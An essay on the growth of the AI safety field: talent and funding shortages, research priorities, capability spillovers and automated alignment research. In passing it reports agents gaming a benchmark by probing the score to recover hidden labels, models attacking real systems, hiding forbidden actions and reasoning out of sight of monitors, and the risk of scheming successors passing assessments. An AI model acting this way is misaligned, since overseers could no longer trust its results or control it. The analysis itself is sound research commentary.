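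If experience matters as much as that reader believes, the field is short of founders and mentors largely because it is short of experienced people. A senior researcher who leaves to start an organisation has less time to supervise, at least until the organisation has senior staff of its own. Kidd has proposed a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which could help if it brings in experienced people from other fields.

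### Money and the shortage at METR

Money still limits training. When MATS was raising funds for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so expanding a programme from 100 to 120 fellows would cost about $816,000. (The programme now advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, which together already exceed his figure. Either costs have risen or many fellows don't use their full allowance.)

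METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose, also had to raise money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for funding and estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

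That summer METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed but that the supply of talent was holding it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, gives METR's size as 35 people and its top advertised salary as $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger. The new commitments would pay 141 people that salary for a year, although METR has other costs and the money may have to last longer. METR's main limit seems to have changed from money to people in under a year.

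Even that salary may not attract them. Chris Painter, METR's president, said its pay is close to what AI companies offer, but without shares. METR refuses money from the leading AI companies and their employees so that it can judge their models freely, and a candidate who already works for one may have to give up a great deal to join. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) criticises a later METR advertisement that offered a specialist in investigating cyberattacks between $402,048 and $578,583.

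### Why good applicants still find no place

Barnes's complaint probably seems odd to applicants the fellowships reject. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd commented that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some had already done AI safety research and could find no better option. The acceptance rate has since fallen by more than two thirds.

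Both accounts can be true because employers are short of people who need little supervision, while many applicants need a lot. For example, an organisation might have ten vacancies and one senior researcher with time to train two beginners. It could fill all ten posts with experienced people. If only beginners apply, it can take on two and must turn away the rest, however promising, and it will still report eight vacancies.

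Employers also have trouble recognising good candidates. Those MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with someone directly, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, because their senior staff had too little time to correct a hiring mistake. Employers can therefore struggle to tell a capable candidate from a weak one if the candidate has no contacts in the field. Some larger organisations had time to supervise more people, but internal limits on staff numbers kept them from hiring.

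Money can let a fellowship add places if it has suitable mentors and too few places, but it can't quickly give METR more experienced candidates. Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that he would be delighted if the whole field had ten times as many people. Ten times as many beginners would do little for METR this year, but they might help in five years.

Better selection would help in the meantime. Some of the employers suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of every fellow. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts some after many attempts. Some must have improved, but others were probably good enough the first time.

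### Access to models and computing power

New researchers who want to study the most advanced AI systems also need permission from the companies that build them, however skilled they are. Few outsiders get such access. METR's staff used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

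Computing can cost as much as staff. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Ottenheimer notes that METR used roughly $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI. That is about 17 times the computing allowance of a MATS fellow, and close to a year's pay for a METR researcher. But theorists need hardly any computing, and many experiments use models that anyone can download.

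Lack of access is the biggest limit for outsiders who want to study unreleased models, and recruiting more of them doesn't increase access. METR has largely overcome that limit, which helps explain why it now notices the shortage of people so strongly.

### Slower or faster growth

Training takes time from research, which is one reason to grow slowly. In the example where the field grows by 21%, suppose each newcomer takes up a tenth of a mentor's year. The 158 mentors then lose about 32 researcher-years, or 5% of the field's work. The 126 people who stay would make up for that in a single year if each did a quarter as much as an established researcher. Mentors are probably better researchers than average, so the real loss is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to outweigh the research these newcomers would do over their careers.

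I think the worry about shared standards is more serious. A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* compared fast growth to "Eternal September", the period starting in 1993 when new users joined Usenet's online forums faster than existing users could teach them the customs. If the field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, about a third of its members will have joined in the past two years. At 50% a year, that share is more than half.

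The evidence that this has already harmed AI safety is mostly personal impressions of MATS. One critic was certain that the typical fellow had become weaker with each recent programme, and claimed that half could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. The critic answered that these mainly measure machine learning skill, which is what the richest employers want. A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. Kidd and the critic may both be right, since fellows can become better engineers while fewer of them have thought hard about the risks.

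Recruits can also end up making AI more capable. One commenter helped with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020, and the participant whose mind they most obviously changed left a job outside machine learning to do capability research at OpenAI. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three early fellows who classed their work as capabilities, one of them at a start-up incubator. Kidd (2023) defended growth in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, citing MATS's estimate that one additional safety researcher offsets 5 to 10 capability researchers. A few such departures would hardly matter at that ratio, but it is a guess by people who run a training programme.

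Kidd argues that the field should grow faster because AI companies have been doubling or tripling in size every year, and safety research has to keep up. He would let anyone take an introductory course and apply strict standards later, when people seek fellowships and grants. He expects the field to achieve more overall, even if the average researcher became less able. His critic objected that people who feel unfairly excluded will learn to game the selection or press for lower standards. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS.

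New laws strengthen the case for speed because they create work with deadlines. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk from advanced models about every four months, as well as annual audits. Illinois passed a milder auditing law in July. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions involved. If the number of experts stays the same, every audit will take some of them away from other safety work. Experienced engineers could fill these jobs soonest. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a federal bill that would have the government do part of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

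## Does a larger field work on the right problems?

More trained researchers will bring a solution closer only if enough of them work on problems that matter. Wentworth, who urges newcomers to find their own approach to alignment, argued in December 2024 that most researchers don't. He had hoped that the field would soon leave its pre-paradigmatic stage and progress much faster, but in his postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he called that hope "basically dead".

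Wentworth thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers work on what is easy to study instead of what most needs solving, which he thinks is how to align systems much more intelligent than people. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there, a mistake known as the streetlight effect.

He linked to earlier essays and asked readers to take the charge as given, so the postmortem mainly explains a failure that many alignment researchers deny. The explanation still deserves attention because the same failure could happen in any growing field whose results are hard to judge.

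### How easy problems could win

Wentworth's main mechanism is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and stays. His funders can see the results but can't easily tell whether they make anyone safer, so they keep paying him.

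A field could shift heavily toward easy problems even if no researcher is lazy or dishonest. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. Each year, 20% of those remaining in the first group and 80% of those remaining in the second produce enough results to continue. After two years, two people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of those left work on easy problems.

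Selection alone is not an argument against growth, because with ten times as many newcomers, 20 people would remain on the hard problems instead of two. Growth does harm only if the 320 people who remain on easy problems make things worse for those 20, for example by deciding what the next newcomers learn. If everyone who remains trains two people in their own subject, 94% of the next group would start on easy problems, instead of half. Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones.

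He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build highly capable AI first, and also needs a safety strategy, consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and can't be done in a race. The other's view could be stretched to justify racing. The company adopts a version of the second view that favors racing even more than the expert's own.

People drift towards easy problems even before anyone has judged their work, which selection does not explain. Wentworth argues that they flinch from the hard ones. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. People would then not notice a failure, so they couldn't learn from it and try again. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She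 then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that partial progress is useful or that near-future AI systems will do the rest, and if someone argues her out of one justification, she will find another.

Flinching is hard to test for because a researcher who simplifies a problem out of fear looks the same to an observer as one who simplifies it because that is a sensible way to begin. Wentworth says he is speculating about what other people are thinking, and he apologises to them for it.

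### Whom to recruit

Wentworth blames the field's recruitment. He says most newcomers of the past few years came through effective altruism clubs at universities, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks they lack the skill to see where to start on the hardest problems, and that nothing can replace years of technical study. They would need roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He doesn't insist on the degree, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he considers a doctorate in machine learning a much weaker sign of general technical skill than one in physics.

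He would also keep such recruits mostly separate from the existing field, so that they get encouragement for working on the hard problems. His model is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory whose participants, he says, mostly saw ways to tackle these problems.

This is advice to recruit differently, not to stop recruiting. It rests on Wentworth's own experience. Someone who sees a way to start on a problem may still be wrong about where that approach leads. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* later wrote that it was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what it calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers must attack the central problem directly, arguing that people with good taste can do great alignment work by following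 their curiosity.

Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, which gives some support to recruiting beyond the usual candidates. The finding is weaker support for keeping those recruits separate from established researchers, because the outsiders in the study were entering an existing field.

### Progress that looked trivial

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like direct work on its central difficulty, and gave capability research as an example. For years, specialists in language argued that neural networks learned only surface patterns, and that making them bigger brought nobody closer to real understanding. Gao thinks they had a point, because networks long struggled with reasoning that people find easy. But they were wrong to conclude that nobody had made progress,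 and those who pursued understanding more directly did no better.

Gao added that capabilities were advancing alarmingly fast even though at least 90% of the papers at a major machine learning conference do nothing to bring highly capable AI closer. A field can therefore succeed even if most of its work is useless.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in language modelling too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger.

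That answers Wentworth well, but it doesn't make a strong case for growth. If Gao's history is right, most of a very large field overlooked the best idea while a few people with enough computing power pursued it. Language modellers could also see their systems' writing improve. Alignment researchers get no such feedback on systems that don't exist yet, so they could follow a mistaken idea for much longer.

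Wentworth proposed judging a piece of work by whether it will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and AI has changed in ways they can't predict. Under this test, which does not depend on popularity, he made an exception for interpretability. He thought most interpretability work was poor, but that it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. This was a large concession, since so many safety researchers work on interpretability.

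He did not extend it to four other areas that Gao defended: scalable oversight, the study of how networks generalise, reward systems that stay reliable when a model tries hard to exploit them, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, though he thought demonstrations of frightening behaviour might have value as political propaganda.

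One of ILIAD's organisers, who felt uneasy about the praise, thought that frightening demonstrations probably influence policy far more than long conceptual essays do. If such demonstrations persuade a government to slow AI development, they also give the researchers Wentworth prefers more time. But a demonstration that reassures politicians could have the opposite effect, and it is difficult to show that any particular demonstration changed a law.

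Another researcher, who disagreed with much of the mainstream approach, defended it because it forces people to try their ideas on real networks. Theorists can easily mistake a beautiful idea for a true one, and an experiment can reveal the mistake. The researcher thought critics should either show that the mainstream approach fails or do better themselves.

Wentworth tried the first in January 2025 with a critique of AI control, which aims to stop a misaligned system from doing harm. One reader who shared his worries welcomed it, complaining that theorists usually repeat the same general objection without engaging with the work. The reader thought many researchers would change direction if someone explained how their own project could fail. Wentworth expected almost nobody to do anything useful as a result of his critique. But control researchers openly say that they are not tackling the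 hardest part of alignment, so the critique was a poor test of whether detailed criticism can change minds.

### What researchers work on

The study that counted 2,328 safety papers at three machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 also gave each paper one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | 25% |
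| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| The nine other topics | 206 | 9% |

Researchers in adversarial robustness and red-teaming study how systems fail when someone tries to fool or misuse them. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of things like goals and decisions, accounts for about one paper in 86. It is close to the kind of work Wentworth wants more of.

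How strongly this supports Wentworth depends on what counts as work on the hard problems. If only agent foundations counts, the share is about 1%. If interpretability counts too, as his exchange with Gao suggests it might, the share is 29%. The disagreement is about which topics matter, so counting papers in each topic can't resolve it. A paper's topic also doesn't show how good the paper is. A careful red-teaming experiment may reveal more about how models pursue goals in general than an agent foundations theorem that nobody ever uses.

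Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the field. The conferences accepted only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, although safety researchers often discuss both elsewhere. Theorists may have even less reason to write for machine learning conferences. Each paper also gets only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception counts under interpretability or deception, but not both.

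The mix of topics has changed as the field has grown. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The number of papers on monitoring, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost zero. New researchers have therefore not all gone into topics that were already popular, though most of the newer topics concern existing models.

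*A genealogy of AI safety*, which sorts events in the field's history by subject, covers a longer period. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and only 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. It is quite possible that the amount of foundational work held steady while the rest of the field expanded. McAleese's list implies that technical staff grew about elevenfold between 2015 and 2025 alone, which roughly matches the fall in the share of foundations and strategy. However, event counts are a poor substitute for headcounts.

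Theory seems to be a small part of the field. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an online overview of technical safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations. *Reverse engineering*, from the same overview, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on taking neural networks apart to see how they function, which is a sixth to a third of McAleese's figure of 600 technical staff.

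One researcher in the 2024 debate argued that work on existing systems is valuable, but that an additional person would do more good working on theory because so few people do. As a rough estimate, if two topics are equally promising and returns are logarithmic in the number of papers already written, one more paper on agent foundations is worth about 24 on interpretability (657/27). The true ratio is probably smaller, since the conferences miss so much theory. Interpretability would still be the better choice for anyone who thinks it is more than 24 times as promising.

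Training programmes show where the next researchers may go. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg regards every project as a bet by senior researchers on what newcomers should learn. Such lists show a change of direction earlier than conference papers do. But mentors have to offer projects that a newcomer can finish in a few months, so the lists probably favour tractable problems even if the same mentors spend their own time on harder ones.

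Fellowships can support work on harder problems. MATS has a theory track that includes agent foundations, and it looks for people with "serious mathematical maturity" who can direct their own research. Wentworth looks for much the same qualities. But Alice gave up after a few months, and a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks gives a theorist even less time to find a way to approach a hard problem.

### When Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

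On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the kind of work for which Wentworth had made an exception. For years the team had mainly tried to fully explain how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

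Lindsey gives several reasons. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigation, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To explain this behavior, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. So far they have learned much of this from the reasoning that models write out, but the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Monitors that examine a model's internal activity could help detect what the written reasoning leaves out.

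The team had also found a complete explanation difficult, and was making more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Someone who agrees with Wentworth would see this as a very clear example. A team with a long-term goal made slow progress, found an easier problem with visible results, and moved to it. Its members also work for a company that needs to release models, so the company benefits from tools that help it this year. The team's reasons may be sincere, but according to Wentworth, people can always find good reasons for such a move.

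Gao's side could reply that the team did what good scientists do. It learned from experiments that one approach was harder than expected and another worked better, and it faced urgent problems that hardly existed when it chose its original goal. Abandoning those problems to protect a long-term plan would have been strange. The team also still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

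Wentworth's own test is one way to judge between these readings. If the new monitors still work on much more capable models, including ones that have learned to disguise their internal activity, the team will have contributed indirectly to the hard problem. If every new generation of models needs new monitors, the critics will have a better case. Results from the next 18 months will show whether the tools are useful, but may not show whether they will keep working as models become more capable.

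It also matters whether anyone continues the older project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If one team changes direction, others can continue the long-term work, but fewer are left to do it when two of the best-known teams change within a year or so.

Interpretability researchers may have given up too soon on studying neurons directly. The idea of superposition, or overlapping features, had persuaded many of them that they couldn't do it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that this goal is more realistic than researchers had come to believe. In 2019 he helped find the original example of superposition, a network that seemed to spread its representation of cars across neurons for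 dogs. He now thinks he misread it, and he knows of no other published example.

In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. He has since studied a newer model with better tools, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. He estimates that roughly 90% of the units he examined have one main function and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. Understanding each neuron is also different from understanding why a model deceives someone.

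If he is right, though, many researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks that were not very tangled. Wentworth considers theirs one of the better problems, but adding people did not quickly expose the mistake.

### Does safety work speed up capability research?

A larger safety field could also leave less time to solve safety problems if it makes AI more capable. In 2026 a former OpenAI researcher argued on LessWrong that the alignment community had driven a large part of capability progress while making little real progress on alignment. The researcher cited the people the community had trained, the methods it had developed and the companies its members had joined or founded.

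WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet, shows how concern about alignment can draw skilled people into work that makes AI more capable. One former researcher remembers colleagues describing it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. This reasoning persuaded several people who cared about alignment to join. Another researcher recalls telling them at the time that the argument was obviously weak. A browsing model may well make fewer factual errors, but it is also plainly a more capable product.

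Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most important example of a method that spread. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The method made chatbots better behaved and much more useful. These counts don't show how much longer companies would have taken to develop something similar on their own. The delay might have been short, because companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions.

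Some safety researchers accepted faster progress because they worried about a "compute overhang". They argued that if people delayed building capable AI while chips improved, someone could later use all the accumulated computing power at once and make a sudden, dangerous leap. Gradual progress would give society more warning. One commenter who used to find this argument extremely convincing now thinks events count against it, because delaying language models by four years would probably not have made later progress much faster.

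The founding of Anthropic is harder to assess. Amodei and Olah, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", were among its founders, and it is now one of the leading AI companies. A critic in the same discussion guessed that about 90% of its safety-minded staff work on capabilities, and thought that if such people had refused to do that work, alignment would have been further ahead by the time AI reached today's level of capability. A defender replied that somebody will build advanced AI, and that it had better be people who worry about it, because if they all leave, only people who don't worry will remain. Both arguments depend on what other companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

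Some researchers have avoided work that might advance AI capabilities, with little reward. In early 2023 an alignment research group in Prague discussed giving language models space to work through problems and building better software to help them act as agents. The group decided that these ideas would mainly advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. One member says that it got almost no credit for this and struggled for several years to keep staff and find funding. Other developers soon pursued both ideas anyway, so the group's restraint probably delayed them little. A rule against all work that might help capabilities would also have drawbacks. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that limiting the questions researchers may ask is bad for science.

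A subtler objection is that if companies can already see a problem, they will work on it anyway, because a misbehaving chatbot is hard to sell. Safety researchers who solve such problems early may therefore mostly help companies release products sooner, while taking years of attention away from less visible problems. This fits Wentworth's complaint, since the visible problems are often the tractable ones.

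The growth of the AI companies has probably weakened at least one of these effects. Ten recruits from the safety community added 3% to OpenAI's staff when it had about 300 employees, but they add only 0.3% at 3,000. If a tenth of the 1,100 people McAleese counted moved to capability research now, they would add about 1% to the 11,000 employees of four leading companies. The safety field would lose 10% of its people, so the main harm from such moves today is the lost safety work. Starting a company that changes the pace of AI development is also much harder for a small group than it was in 2021.

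Methods are different, because a company can use one without hiring the person who invented it. A large company can copy a published technique as easily as a small one can, and has more models to use it on. Safety papers could therefore speed up capability research even if the people who write them never change jobs.

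## How does AI research labour change the value of adding people?

AI systems now do part of the work of the 600 technical researchers McAleese counted. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to a company figure cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

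Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI systems one company could run as researchers if those systems became as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and an agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Even 2 million would be more than 3,000 times McAleese's count.

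Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that today's systems are not that good. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work its staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### What AI systems had done by late 2026

The two most detailed experiments in automated alignment research come from Anthropic and its fellows programme. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude agents to work on a miniature version of a central alignment problem, how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the strong model as good as if the labels had been right. The score is

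performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favoured the agents. They worked 800 hours in total, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days, and they could invent methods instead of only tuning existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them fit their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-sized Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

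The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, where they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.

That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five agents searched for ways to retrain a small model so that it scored better on three to five public tests without becoming less capable. For every fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times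 larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they note that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 they paid a person.

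In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some of that training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

In both experiments, people chose the problem, built the tests, wrote the rules and set up the monitoring, and the agents did most of the remaining work. The agents also relied on what people had already published. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review that began each run, the agents' improvement on sycophancy fell from 29.4% of the possible gain to 20.7%, although the researchers ran each version only once.

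### Adding or multiplying

How much a newcomer is worth beside such systems depends on how human and AI labour combine. A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two possibilities. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference who does it:

total research = people + AI researchers

In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems and judge their results, so the total depends on how much AI work each person can handle:

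total research = people × AI-assisted output per person

Suppose the field has 600 people, and AI systems bring its output to the level of about 60,000 researchers.

| | No AI researchers | AI labour adds | AI labour multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research, in researcher-years per year | 600 | 60,600 | 60,000 |
| What one more person adds | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| One more person's share of the earlier total | 1/600 | 1/60,600 | 1/600 |

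In the additive model, a newcomer does as much research as before, but that research adds less to progress. If returns are logarithmic, progress depends on the proportional increase in research, so one more person adds roughly a hundredth of the progress they would have added without AI. In the multiplicative model, they add exactly as much progress as before, because each new person puts another hundred AI researchers to use. This assumes there is enough computing power to run another hundred. If there isn't, newcomers mostly take AI researchers away from their colleagues.

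The additive model fits tasks that AI systems can do from start to finish and that can be scored automatically, such as finding a training method that does well on a fixed set of tests. The multiplicative model fits tasks in which someone has to decide what to test, whether a result means what it seems to mean, or what to do next. Most projects include both kinds of task. A project might take a researcher ten days, eight for running experiments and two for judging them. If AI systems do the eight days' work almost instantly, each person can finish five projects in the time one used to take. After that, faster AI systems hardly help, but 10% more people can still finish 10% more projects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a whole this way, with the tasks that AI can't yet do becoming the bottleneck.

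A task can also move from one model to the other. One reader of the forum post did not expect the need for human supervisors to last very long, and the two experiments provide some evidence for this. In April, agents did much better when people assigned each of them a different broad direction. In August, with a newer Claude, agents did equally well whether they started from a human researcher's idea or chose their own. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the newer Claude may not be the reason. But on problems with good automatic scores, people may no longer need to choose the direction.

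### Research that is hard to check

Much alignment research cannot be scored well automatically. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing such work to AI systems could leave people confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research intends harm.

One possible research programme moves up one generation of AI at a time. It starts with an agent that people have confirmed is not secretly scheming. This agent and human researchers work out how to align the next, slightly more capable one. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research at each step, until their role resembles that of a funding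 body that reads reports and decides what to pay for.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can say, for example, whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one may well be such a task.

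Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes on these tasks to be harder to find than people's. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later, the AI systems' arguments may become too strange for people to follow.

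Papers that are each sound can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten mislead only when the same assumption about how models work is wrong, the chance is one in five. When AI agents do the research, they are especially likely to share assumptions if they share their training. Researchers in most sciences eventually discover such mistakes, as physicists did with the ether that was supposed to carry light, but in alignment, developers may discover one only after deploying the system.

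AI research labour increases the need for people who can judge results, but it is hard to say by how much. If 60,000 automated researchers each finished one paper a month, 600 people would have to read about five papers each on every working day. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve the load, but it would do little about errors that all reviewers tend to miss, unless the new ones had different training and noticed different things. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few papers for people to check, which would need fewer but better reviewers.

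Bowkis and colleagues predict that AI systems' research errors will be harder to catch than people's, but they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has measured the difference. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. However, their task had a score, and they also expect agents to produce methods that are hard to verify if developers reward them only for results.

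### The race with automated capability research

Automated safety research may still come too late if the same AI systems speed up capability research just as much. Suppose that, at today's pace, safety researchers need ten years to make a certain kind of system safe, and capability researchers need eight years to build it. If AI makes both five times as fast, the safety work takes two years and the system arrives after 1.6, so the safety researchers are still late. If safety research becomes ten times as fast and capability research only five times, they finish with about seven months to spare. Equal acceleration also leaves less time for anything that stays at human speed, such as passing laws.

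Several researchers expect AI labour to help capability research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that safety is harder to measure, so AI systems have less to aim at. Chen and colleagues add that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Worse faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and fixes for those will be slow to test. But capability research also depends heavily on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Theoretical safety work needs little computing power, so it could gain more from the same labour if AI systems learned to do it reliably.

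*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this balance. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, with half of the computing power going to capability research and 5% to safety research, this period lasts 18 months. The danger of an irreversible loss of human control grows with capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model.

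A regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed roughly 1% a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so safety researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the company's computing goes to safety, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, its usual 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

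Gan also describes a policy that does keep both promises if productivity is at least about 21% above that minimum. The company first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its computing has kept growing, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

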